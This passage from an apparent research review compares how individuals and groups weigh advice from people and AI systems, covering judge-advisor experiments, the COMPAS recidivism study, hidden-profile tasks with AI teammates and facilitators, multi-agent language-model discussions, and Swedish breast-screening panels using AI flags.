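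In the first study, 299 university students answered fifteen questions, alone or in pairs. Nine of the questions, such as what percentage of households own pets, came from Minson and Mueller. The researchers chose three others because people's guesses scatter fairly evenly around the true value, and three because nearly everyone errs in the same direction. They checked this with the bracketing rate, which is how often two people's estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. It is 50% when people have no shared bias and their errors are independent.

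| Questions | Bracketing rate | Weight of advice, individuals | Weight of advice, pairs | First error, individuals | First error, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original percentages | 9% | 0.34 | 0.22 | 15.8 points | 15.8 points |
| Little shared bias | 49% | 0.40 | 0.23 | 56% | 32% |
| Strong shared bias | 1% | 0.39 | 0.27 | 282% | 191% |

Pairs gave the advice less weight on all three kinds of question. They were much more accurate than individuals on the questions with little shared bias, but not at all on the original ones. (The researchers had not expected pairs to do better on the strongly biased questions too.)

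The second and third studies, with 250 students each, added pairs whose members wrote down private estimates before talking. In the second study, the mean weights on advice were 0.31 for individuals, 0.21 for pairs that talked at once and 0.19 for pairs whose members first judged alone. In the third, they were 0.30, 0.23 and 0.21. Private estimates made pairs more accurate. Pooled over the three studies, the average error on the original questions was 16.2 points for individuals, 15.3 for pairs that talked at once and 14.2 for pairs whose members first judged alone. Pairs that talked at once lost some of the benefit of a second opinion, but they took about the same amount of advice as the other pairs.

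Pairs were more confident than individuals in all three studies, but across the combined data, confidence accounted for only about 10% of the difference in how much weight they gave to advice. This is less than Minson and Mueller thought.

The average weight for pairs was within 0.0004 of two thirds of the average for individuals, as expected if pairs count opinions correctly and then discount advice as much as individuals do. Schultze and colleagues therefore propose that a group of n people gives one adviser 2/(n + 1) times the weight an individual would. If individuals give 0.30, a group of three would give 0.15 and a group of twelve about 0.05. They have tested the formula only on pairs and note that larger groups can differ, for instance by splitting into a majority and a minority.

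### A bias shared with the adviser

Schultze and colleagues treat shared bias and anchoring on the first number mentioned as two reasons why partners' opinions overlap, and therefore why a pair should take more advice. But the two affect the benchmark weight differently. Suppose each person's estimate is off by the same bias plus an independent error, and a pair averages its members' estimates. If the adviser is another person with the same bias, the bias stays in the final estimate whatever weight the pair gives the advice, so with squared error the benchmark is a third, however large the bias. Anchoring makes the partners' errors overlap with each other but not with the adviser's, so it raises the benchmark towards a half.

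The result is very different for an adviser without the bias. If a model had no bias and its errors varied as much as one person's independent errors, its benchmark weight for a pair would be about 0.56 on the original questions, where people's bias averaged 0.88 standard deviations of their estimates. On the strongly biased questions, where the bias was 2.07 standard deviations, the weight would be 0.83. A pair that gave the model a weight of 0.2 on those questions, about what pairs gave a fellow student, would get less than half the possible improvement.

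The experiments with human advisers can't show how badly pairs would use a good machine's advice. Pairs who give another student's advice a weight of 0.2 may be only slightly wrong. Giving the same weight to a model that lacks the pair's shared bias would lead to larger errors, but the pair has no easy way of knowing that it is biased.

### Groups can be better at telling good advice from bad

Giving advice little weight on average is less harmful if groups reject mainly bad advice. Kim, Lee and Jun (2020), in *Individual and group advice taking in judgmental forecasting*, compared individuals and groups who received forecasts of reasonable or unreasonable quality. Groups were again more confident and relied less on the advice, but they were better than individuals at telling good advice from bad. They also relied on it more when their members' first forecasts differed more. Ryang and Whang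 (2022), in *The Role of External Advice in Forming Individuals and Groups Decision-making Process*, also found that individuals took more advice than groups on a forecasting task.

In the last of Kim and colleagues' three studies, participants learned the actual outcomes and could work out how good the advice had been. Groups and individuals then relied on the advice equally, and both discounted it more than without feedback. Groups were still better at telling good advice from bad. Kim and colleagues conclude that groups forecast better than individuals in every condition they tested except when people know the advice is consistently reliable.

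That exception matters most for a good model with a known record. A group can gain by catching unreasonable advice, but when all the advice is good, the group's extra confidence mostly makes it listen less. A calibrated model falls somewhere in between, because the group can predict how often it will be wrong but not which recommendations will be wrong.

### When groups followed a model more

The best-known experiment on groups and machine advice found the opposite. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to predict whether real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Participants saw each defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk score that many US states have used. The score runs from 1 to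 10, but participants saw only "will reoffend" for scores of 5 or more and "will not reoffend" for lower scores.

Participants first practised on eight cases with feedback and saw that the model was about as accurate as they were (62.5% against 63.1%). They then judged six more cases without feedback. Of the participants, 93 decided alone and 233 formed 92 groups, which had to agree on one answer for each case in an online chat. Groups were meant to have three members, but dropouts reduced 43 of them to pairs.

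Groups gave the same answer as the model in 73% of cases and individuals in 60%. Groups followed the model more often than individuals did both when it was right (76% vs. 63%) and when it was wrong (68% vs. 53%). They were no better than individuals at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The groups' extra deference made little difference to accuracy, which was 57.8% for groups and 55.3% for individuals. The model was right on only 56.7% of the profiles in the pool, so following it more often could not change accuracy much. If it had been right 85% of the time and people had followed its right and wrong answers at the same rates, groups would have scored about 69% and individuals 61%, both far below the model alone.

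Groups followed the model selectively. The model wrongly predicted reoffending in 44.4% of profiles of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 11.1% for White defendants who did not. Yet groups were only 1.8 points less accurate for Black defendants than for White ones, while individuals had a gap of 14 points. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they rightly rejected the model's answer (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale).

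The experiment is now partly of historical interest because the advice came from an old score with modest accuracy, which gave no probability or reasons and could not answer questions. The experiment also does not test calibrated advice, because participants could not tell a defendant with a score of 5 from one with a 10.

### The model as starting point and tiebreaker

Chiang and colleagues read the groups' chats and found that some groups started their discussion with the model's prediction. One member's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction", and others began by briefly summarizing the defendant's record and the prediction. The group then often discussed whether the model was right instead of starting from the case itself. The interface encouraged this, since a "risk analysis bot" posted the prediction as the first message in every chat.

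Other groups used the model to settle disagreements. In one chat about a car theft, a member thought the defendant might reoffend but wasn't sure, and another thought he would not. A third member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first then went along with the others. In another group, a member said that the case could go either way and that the model predicted reoffending. Another member objected that it was only a second offence and that the defendant had committed the first as a juvenile, and the group decided against the model's prediction.

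Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the model's answer when their members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member has a strong opposing view. The chats are consistent with this, but they are only examples and don't show how often it happens, and some groups never mentioned the model.

Using the model to break ties could have a large effect even if group members trust it no more than individuals do. Suppose each member decides independently and follows the model as often as the people who decided alone. A group of three takes the majority's answer. A pair follows the model unless both partners reject it, because the model settles any disagreement. For the study's 43 pairs and 49 groups of three, this would give the following rates.

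| | Individuals | Groups, calculated | Groups, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 60% | 74% | 73% |
| Model right | 63% | 77% | 76% |
| Model wrong | 53% | 65% | 68% |

The fit is close, but other explanations would produce similar numbers. The members all read the same profile, so their opinions were surely not independent. The calculation also implies that pairs followed the model about 84% of the time and groups of three only about 65%, a prediction that tests the idea better than the averages do.

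If tiebreaking explains the result, we can learn little about trust from it. A committee that uses a model only to break ties ignores it when members agree and defers to it completely when they split. This would make sense if the model were better on the cases that divide people, but those cases may be hard for the model too.

### When groups resisted an AI's mistakes

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, had 22 master's students work alone and others work face to face in six groups of four, though the error counts in the results imply seven groups. Both the individuals and the groups solved 19 four-choice logic puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot that gave reasons for its answers. The chatbot was right on 13 puzzles (68%). The researchers made its first nine answers correct to build trust and put all six errors in the second half.

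Every participant first answered privately and stated their confidence. The "AI-first" groups then saw the chatbot's answer and had two minutes to discuss it and decide. The "group-first" groups agreed on an answer in one minute, then saw the chatbot's answer and had another minute to reconsider.

| | Correct before discussion or advice | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first groups | 58% | 79% |
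| Group-first groups | 50% | 75% |
| Individuals | not comparable | 69% |

For groups, the first column shows the result of combining members' private answers, weighted by confidence. Groups finished ahead of the chatbot and individuals finished about level with it, but with so few groups, neither lead was statistically significant.

Natali and colleagues measured automation bias, which they define as giving up a right answer for a wrong one after wrong advice. Groups did this significantly less often than individuals. The opposite error, keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, was about equally common in both. Group-first groups showed less automation bias than AI-first groups, but they also kept their own wrong answers more often.

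The group-first groups still used the chatbot a great deal, though they were harder to persuade to give up a right answer. Natali and colleagues call discussion with peers the most powerful boost to performance, but in these groups discussion before the advice reduced the total number of errors only from 38 to 32, while the minute after the advice reduced it from 32 to 19. The researchers also ran the experiment before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, using a chatbot that failed a third of such puzzles, so the experiment is weak evidence of how groups would treat a current chatbot.

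### Why the results differ

Chiang's and Natali's experiments differ in almost every feature, and both differ from the experiments with human advisers.

| Experiment | Adviser | Judgment before the advice | Form of answer | Contact | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minson and Mueller (2012) | People | Joint | Number | Discussion | Gave less weight |
| Schultze and colleagues (2019) | People | Joint, sometimes private too | Number | Same room | Gave less weight |
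| Chiang and colleagues | COMPAS score | None | Yes or no | Anonymous chat | Followed it more |
| Natali and colleagues | Simulated chatbot | Private, sometimes joint too | One of four | Face to face | Less often misled |

The findings conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. Chiang and colleagues counted every answer that matched the model's wrong prediction, including those that people would have given anyway. Natali and colleagues counted only correct answers that people abandoned. A group could therefore often give the same wrong answer as the model but rarely be misled by it.

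The most plausible substantive difference is whether the group had its own answer before it saw the advice. A joint answer takes effort to reach, so members may be reluctant to reopen it, while a group without one needs somewhere to start. Private answers seem to matter less. In Schultze and colleagues' studies, pairs whose members had first judged alone took about as much advice as pairs that had talked at once. The difference between Natali's two kinds of group fits this explanation. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, an INSEAD working paper, fits it too, since teams adopted a model's advice more readily when they received it early.

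But individuals in Chiang's experiment also saw the prediction before judging, and they followed it less than groups did. Early advice could therefore explain the gap only if it affects groups more than individuals, which nobody has tested directly.

Yes-or-no questions give a model more opportunities to break ties than numerical estimates do, because two people who estimate 20 and 40 can settle on 30, but two who disagree on yes or no can't compromise. This fits Chiang's result, but Natali's groups were less often misled even though their four-option puzzles didn't allow a compromise either. The results may differ because a group member can prove the answer to a logic puzzle but not that a defendant will reoffend.

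The adviser being a machine can't by itself explain why groups follow advice more, because Natali's adviser was also presented as a machine. But it may matter when members disagree. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) found in five studies that consumers avoided algorithms less when deciding jointly than when deciding alone, partly because they cared more about neutrality when deciding together. Joint deciders were also more likely to use an algorithm when their goals differed. This would make a model an attractive tiebreaker, since choosing its answer doesn't mean siding with either partner. However, these consumers were choosing between a human and an algorithmic recommender, not deciding how much weight to give a recommendation.

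*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, reports that individuals are not averse to algorithmic advice and even prefer it. If the same is true of groups, the low weights in the experiments with human advisers may underestimate how much weight groups would give a machine's advice.

**Chat or face to face.** Chiang's participants were anonymous, met once and were paid small sums. The researchers also removed anyone who was inactive for more than two minutes. Going along with the model was a quick way to finish. Colleagues who have to defend a decision in front of each other may put in more effort. However, the pairs in Pulford and colleagues' experiment coordinated equally well in person and by instant message. Nobody seems to have compared the two settings using machine advice and the same task.

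Chiang and colleagues also compared groups by how differently their members thought. They used each person's earlier answers to infer their beliefs about how race and the seriousness of the charge affect the risk of reoffending. They classed a group as highly diverse only if every pair of members had clearly different beliefs, which was true of 13 of the 92 groups. These groups followed the model 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest, but they were not significantly more accurate.

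This result counts against the tiebreaker explanation, because diverse groups should disagree more and so need the model more often. The definition of diversity also favours pairs, where a tiebreaker should matter most, since a group of three qualifies only if all three members differ from each other. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that groups relied on advice more when they disagreed more. Chiang and colleagues had only 13 diverse groups and tested many measures, and they themselves warn against reading much into the difference, so it weakens the tiebreaker explanation without refuting it.

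### The comparison nobody has made

No study appears to have given individuals and groups the same calibrated probabilities, varied whether they made their own judgment first and whether the adviser was a person or a machine, and compared the weight they gave the advice with a known benchmark. Without such a study, we can't tell whether groups as such rely on machines too much or too little.

The rainfall task that Schultze and Chen designed for individuals could be adapted for groups. Suppose each of three members sees two different weather-station readings, and the adviser's estimate uses six others of the same precision. The benchmark weight on the advice is 0.5 for the group, because the adviser has half of the twelve readings, and 0.75 for one member deciding alone. Researchers could then test whether a group gives the advice less weight than an individual does because it has more information,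 as it should, or for some other reason. To test probabilities instead of estimates, they could have the adviser state the chance that rainfall exceeds a certain level.

Varying the order and the adviser's label gives four conditions. With 50 individuals and 50 groups of three in each condition, the experiment would need 800 people, about as many as took part in Schultze and colleagues' three studies together. It would still not test what happens when members hold facts that support different conclusions, as is common in committees.

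## Experiments on groups whose members hold different facts

In most of the group experiments described so far, all members worked from the same material. Organisations often set up a committee because its members know different things, and an AI adviser may have facts that none of them has. Psychologists study this situation with hidden profiles, which are group tasks in which the facts everyone holds favour a wrong option and only the facts held by single members show the right one.

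### How a hidden profile works

Suppose three officials have to choose between two building firms. Six facts favour Firm A and four favour Firm B, and all ten matter equally. Every official knows the four facts that favour B. Each also knows two of the facts that favour A, which the other officials don't know.

| | Official 1 | Official 2 | Official 3 | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for Firm A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
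| Facts for Firm B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Better firm on these facts | B | B | B | A |

A vote would go three to none for the wrong firm, although the officials together hold enough facts to see that A is better.

The officials have to exchange their facts, because exchanging only probabilities would not help them. Suppose the two firms start out equally likely to be the better choice, and each fact multiplies the odds in favour of its firm by 1.5. Each official then correctly gives A a 31% chance of being the better choice, and averaging their figures also gives 31%. Multiplying their odds, as one would for independent evidence, gives 8%, because this counts the four facts for B three times. The right figure, based on all ten facts, is 69%. No formula can recover it from the three probabilities alone, because the officials would give the same probabilities if they all knew the same two facts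 for A, and 31% would then be right.

Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced tasks in which group members hold different facts in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, and found that groups talk more about facts that everyone knows than about facts that only one member knows. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) reviewed later research in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), their meta-analysis of 24 studies found that groups are much more likely to choose the right option when every member starts with all the facts.

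Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, report results for people on three such tasks. Members chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards. People who had every fact from the start chose correctly 60.4% of the time, so discussion closed only about half of the gap.

### Why groups miss the answer

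Brodbeck and colleagues (2007) explain these failures with three processes. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) measured these processes in teams with and without an AI.

Groups discuss shared facts more than unshared ones, partly because more people can mention them. If each official has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know, a fact that all three know has a 66% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. On average, the panel hears 2.6 of the four shared facts for B and 1.8 of the six unshared facts for A. An official who remembers every fact they knew or heard ends up with an average of 3.2 facts for A and 4 for B, and still prefers B. For the average to favor A, the officials would each have to mention more than half of what they know. In Zercher and colleagues' experiment, teams without an AI mentioned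 58% of the shared facts and 39% of the unshared ones.

Members also bargain over the preferences they had before the discussion. If all three officials open by naming Firm B, there seems to be nothing left to discuss. Of the teams without an AI, 92% chose a candidate whom at least one member had favoured beforehand. People also tend to mention facts that support their own first choice, as Alsobay and colleagues note. (The Delphi method tries to weaken such pressures by having panel members answer anonymously.)

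The remaining process is confirmation. When one official mentions a shared fact, the others can say they have heard it too. An unshared fact rests on one person's word, so listeners give it less credence. Confirmation guards against faulty memory, but members who confirm a shared fact add no new evidence, just as the officials who all relied on one phone call from the contractor added none. The unshared fact is the one that should change listeners' minds, because it is new to them.

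### What this implies for a machine's evidence

An AI's evidence is often unshared. A forecast based on thousands of past building projects rests on data that no official has seen or could vouch for. All three processes then work against the forecast, because it comes up once, it may contradict what the members already prefer, and nobody can confirm it. Good calibration doesn't solve this problem, because the panel sees a single forecast and calibration can be judged only over many.

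In the example of the two firms, a calibrated AI that holds all ten facts gives A 69%, while each of the three officials is 69% sure of B. The AI is exactly as confident as each official it contradicts, and it is outnumbered. Yet the right weight on its advice is 1, because it has every fact the officials have. A second calibrated AI, which holds only Official 1's six facts, gives A 31%. It adds no information, but its agreement with the panel could easily look like confirmation. The officials can't tell which AI's advice to give more weight unless they know which facts each AI has.

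Some caution about unconfirmed facts is reasonable, since language models sometimes invent them. Suppose a fact would raise the probability of an option from 50% to 75% if it were true, and one in five of the AI's facts is invented and carries no information. The panel should then move to 70% (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50%), so this doubt justifies a modest discount but not ignoring the fact.

Experimenters construct hidden profiles so that first impressions mislead. In everyday decisions, the facts everyone knows may well favor the right choice more often than not. These experiments are good evidence of how groups go wrong, but they can't show how often they do.

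### An AI teammate with all the facts or some of them

Zercher and colleagues had 215 students in 81 teams act as an airline's selection committee and choose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. Each candidate had ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good and three bad, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student saw three good and three bad attributes for the best candidate, but four good and two bad for each of the others, so a student who just counted good and bad attributes would prefer one of the others.

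The students had ten minutes to memorise their lists, recorded a first preference, and then talked face to face for up to half an hour. The experimenters told them that each person had some unique information and that one candidate was best. Some teams could also type questions to a chatbot called Alex, but did not know how much information it had.

| Team | Number of teams | Chose the best candidate |
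|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25 | 28% |
| Three people and an AI with every fact | 28 | 68% |
| Two people and an AI with the third person's list | 28 | 29% |

The fully informed AI recommended the best candidate, and 79% of teams followed it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The partly informed AI recommended one of the wrong candidates, as anyone with only its information would, and 41% of teams chose that candidate.

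The fully informed AI made teams less likely to stick with their first preferences. More than a third of the teams that had it chose a candidate with the lowest level of support before the discussion. In the other two conditions, teams rarely chose the best candidate unless a member already favoured that candidate. All eight successful teams with a partly informed AI had such a member, as did six of the seven successful teams without an AI.

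Teams were right to reject the partly informed AI's recommendation, but they also failed to use its facts, which were accurate, even though they discussed the facts that only the AI held about three times as intensively as teams without an AI did. They also asked the chatbot for advice more often and questioned its answers more. Of the teams that got the partly informed AI's complete list, 23% chose the best candidate, compared with 82% of those that got the fully informed AI's complete list.

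Zercher and colleagues suggest that teams distrusted facts that no human member could confirm. Trust in the partly informed AI was lower than in the other AI condition, at 3.21 against 3.47 on a five-point scale. But students rated their trust after the decision, so a bad recommendation or a frustrating conversation could equally have lowered it. The two AI conditions also differed in the number of people, the number of facts and whether the advice was right, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of confirmation. Replacing one human member with an AI that had the same list did not change accuracy, so unconfirmed facts seem to have helped about as little when they came from a machine as when they came from a person.

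It is also unclear why the fully informed AI helped so much. It supplied the answer, but it also led teams to mention 79% of the unshared facts instead of 39%. Because the students worked from memory, it could remind them of facts they had forgotten. Testing an AI that listed all the facts without recommending anyone would show how much of the gain came from the recommendation.

The chatbot ran on a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, many generations behind the models of late 2026, and mostly responded only when asked. Telling it the members' own facts was one of the less common ways teams used it, though this would have let it work out the right answer. A current model could ask each member for their facts and combine them, so the result for the partly informed AI may be out of date.

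### A facilitator that doesn't know the answer

An AI can also try to improve the discussion without contributing any facts. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 138 groups of three strangers, who discussed three candidates for a professorship by text chat. The researchers gave each candidate a rating of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and the right choice was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone saw four of the attributes, and each member saw two more.

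| Exceptional ratings seen by | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The group together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

This is a mild hidden profile, because the members start out divided and one of them already favours the right candidate.

The facilitator, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, had no access to the ratings. After new messages, it scored how useful each of three interventions would be and sent the best one if its score was high enough:

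- a summary of the attributes that the group had discussed, to help members keep track of them
- a nudge to a member who had contributed little
- a devil's advocate message, which made the case for a rival candidate when the group seemed to agree too quickly

In some groups everyone saw these messages, while in others each member had a private facilitator. A third set of groups had no facilitator.

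| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Private facts about that candidate mentioned, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Repetition of public facts, relative to no facilitator | 1 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Success where two or three members had seen enough to prefer the best candidate | 9 of 18 | 11 of 13 | 16 of 23 |
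| Success in the other groups | 6 of 28 | 15 of 33 | 10 of 23 |

Only the shared facilitator significantly increased disclosure of private facts, and only the private facilitator significantly reduced repetition of public facts. The repetition figures are adjusted for the number of messages groups sent and the number of facts they covered.

The last two rows suggest that better disclosure explains little of the gain. If groups with the shared facilitator had used their facts only as well as groups without one, their extra knowledge would have raised success from 32.6% to about 36%. Groups with private facilitators were well informed less often than groups without any, yet they succeeded as often as groups with a shared facilitator. These are small numbers, and Córdova and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

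Most of the improvement must have come from how members used the facts or from their greater willingness to agree. Success required a unanimous vote, so a group that split two to one for the best candidate counted as a failure. Groups with a facilitator sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, and their odds of voting unanimously were more than four times as high. Some groups may therefore have succeeded because a reluctant third member agreed with the other two, even though no member judged the candidates better. Counting majority votes too would help separate the two effects.

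The facilitator knew from its instructions which attributes each member held privately, though not the ratings, so it could prompt the right person about funding or teaching. An AI that joins a meeting without a briefing lacks this kind of information, although a committee's chair often knows who is responsible for what.

### When more facts don't lead to better choices

Alsobay and colleagues found no such gain with a harder task. They asked 281 groups of five people to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With each good fact counted as +1 and each bad one as −1, the best city scored 6 and a rival scored 2. But on the facts each member held, the rival scored 3 and the best city 1 or 2, so all five started out favouring the rival. Groups discussed the choice for ten minutes with no help, with a message urging them to share what they knew, with a human facilitator,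 or with an AI facilitator built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The AI facilitator got groups to mention about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, a larger increase than with either the message or the human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI's groups, compared with 39% of groups without help. The AI addressed individual members by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators.

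Groups with the AI facilitator nevertheless chose the best city only 23% of the time, against 31% without help, 21% with the message and 30% with a human facilitator. These differences were not statistically significant. If groups had simply added up the facts they mentioned, 63% of those with the AI facilitator and 60% of those without help would have chosen the best city, so a failure to share facts was only part of the problem. Groups' choices were much more strongly associated with the balance of facts about the rival city than with the balance of facts about the best one, perhaps because every member had liked the rival from the start. The AI facilitator was instructed to keep a running score of pros and cons, but this wasn't enough to change the choice.

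The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First preferences | Each member's facts favoured a different candidate | All members' facts favoured the same wrong city |
| Facilitator's timing | When a message seemed useful | Every 90 seconds, and when someone addressed it |
| Argued against early agreement | Yes | No |
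| Knew which attributes each member held | Yes | No |
| Success | All members voted for the best option | Most members reported the best option as the group's choice |
| Without and with an AI facilitator | 32.6% and 56.5% | 31% and 23% |

Members' starting preferences probably matter most. Three people who disagree already have a reason to compare facts, while five people who agree can decide quickly without comparing them. The devil's advocate messages are meant for groups that agree, but Córdova and colleagues used them in groups that were divided from the start. Nobody seems to have tested them on Alsobay and colleagues' harder task.

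A master's thesis by Hsu (2026), *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, supports the view that drawing out facts is not enough. Teams of three worked on a hidden profile task with an AI agent in a messaging app. Depending on the team, the agent asked questions, integrated what members had said, did both, or stayed silent. Questions drew out more unshared facts but increased members' mental load and made their decisions worse. Integration improved members' experience but did not draw out enough facts. Doing both partly offset these drawbacks, but the teams with the silent agent were the most accurate.

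A facilitator of this kind doesn't give advice, so there is no weight of advice to measure and its calibration doesn't matter. It can only help a group use what its members already know. When an AI has information that nobody else has, as a good forecasting model does, the group still has to take its evidence seriously. Facilitation could help if it led members to examine the evidence behind a forecast, but neither experiment included one.

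### How an AI changes the conversation

An AI teammate can change how people talk to each other, whatever it knows. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025) analysed conversations between people and a GPT-4 agent, which often dominated and drove the group's planning and decisions. This could help when the agent holds the decisive facts, but if it holds only facts everyone already has, its dominance could make the discussion dwell on them even more.

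In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) had 905 people discuss a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing in groups of three. Some groups included one or two undisclosed AI agents, which people were poor at detecting. Contrarian agents lowered the quality of the discussion and made people feel less safe speaking up. Supportive agents improved the discussion without affecting how safe people felt.

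This is a reason for caution about using an AI to challenge a group's first preference, since members who feel less safe may also be less willing to mention an awkward fact. But Yan and colleagues' agents were contrarian throughout. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator objected only when agreement seemed premature, and people rated their groups' mutual respect and discussion about the same with or without it.

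*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports more encouraging effects. When AI participants joined a discussion, far fewer contributions went unanswered, and the people expressed a wider range of ideas. An unshared fact that gets a reply is more likely to stay in the discussion than one that everyone ignores. But none of these three studies used a hidden profile, so they can't show whether groups would make better decisions.

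### Language models fail the same test

Groups of AI agents can fail in similar ways, even though the agents don't tire or feel embarrassed. Li and colleagues tested 15 language models on 65 hidden profiles, with copies of a model playing the members of a group. A single copy that received all the facts was right 80.7% of the time on average, while groups of copies that each held some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion.

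In one task, four agents choose where to go in an emergency. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to the west, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold facts that together suggest the tunnel to the east is blocked. The driveway up the hill is the only good way out, but no agent can know this until the others share their facts.

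On a sample of 18 tasks, the researchers changed how the agents communicated.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| One agent summarises every round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds of exchange, then a decision | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 93% | 98% |

The models combined the facts almost perfectly once all of them had been shared, but they failed to mention them all. Instructing them to share everything was less effective than forcing disclosure, and raised GPT-4.1 to only 47% on three of the tasks. The groups in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment had trouble both sharing facts and combining them, and often chose the wrong city even when the facts they had mentioned favoured the right one.

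Discussion among GPT-4.1 agents improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Having one agent argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

The benchmark is biased towards large gaps, because most of its tasks were kept only if GPT-4.1 could usually solve them with all the facts and rarely with just some of them. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. But better individual reasoning did not reliably lead to better group performance, and some versions of GPT-5 did no better than smaller, older models.

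A committee might therefore be wrong to treat agreement among several AI agents as strong evidence, even if each agent has read different documents, because the agents may have used only the information they all had. Asking each agent for its facts before asking for a recommendation would avoid much of this problem.

Li and colleagues tested the two-round exchange procedure only with models, but it could also work for people. Each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the current favourite might be wrong. After the second round, each summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, then votes. The procedure might help people share facts more than weigh them, unless the reasons against the favourite also weaken their initial preferences.

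## Observation of expert panels that use machine advice

The groups in the experiments so far were mostly students or online workers, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. In breast screening, panels of radiologists decide many times a week whether to act on a machine's warning. Their records cover thousands of real decisions, but only some of the outcomes are known right away.

### How the ScreenTrustCAD trial worked

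*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists separately examined each woman's mammograms without knowing the other's assessment. A commercial AI system from the Korean company Lunit scored the same images and flagged exams that scored 53.4 or higher.

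If any of the three flagged an exam, two radiologists, not necessarily the two who had first read the images, met for a consensus discussion. They knew their colleagues' decisions and could see the AI's score and its outline of any suspicious area. They then either dismissed the flag or recalled the woman for more images, followed by a biopsy if the suspicion remained.

The AI was a strong adviser. Among 55,581 women, sending only the AI's flags to the panel would have led to 861 recalls and 246 detected cancers, compared with 1,629 recalls and 250 cancers if only the two radiologists' flags had been sent. With all three readers, the hospital found 269 cancers.

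### What the panel did with each kind of flag

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the panel's decisions by who or what had flagged the exam. The last column of the table shows the number of cancers found divided by the total number of flags of that kind, including those the panel dismissed.

| Who flagged the exam | Exams | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 100 flags |
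|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28 |

The panel recalled women about three times as often when one radiologist had flagged the exam as when only the AI had. Yet the AI-only flags led to twice as many detected cancers per flag. This suggests the panel gave the AI too little weight compared with a colleague. The panel was right to dismiss most flags of both kinds, since recalling all 1,886 women whom only the AI had flagged would have alarmed many healthy people.

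The difference between 1.0 and 0.5 detected cancers per 100 exams is based on 28 cancers, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 9 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The rows with two flags are much stronger evidence. When only one radiologist flags an exam, the rate is 0.5 per 100. It rises to 9.7 if the AI also flags the exam but the second radiologist does not, and to only 1.4 if the second radiologist flags it but the AI does not. The panel nevertheless recalled 57% of the women when the second flag came from the other radiologist and 39% when it came from the AI.

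Missed cancers are unlikely to explain this. The exams that both radiologists flagged would match the rate of 9.7 only if about 52 of the 269 women whom the panel dismissed in that group had cancer.

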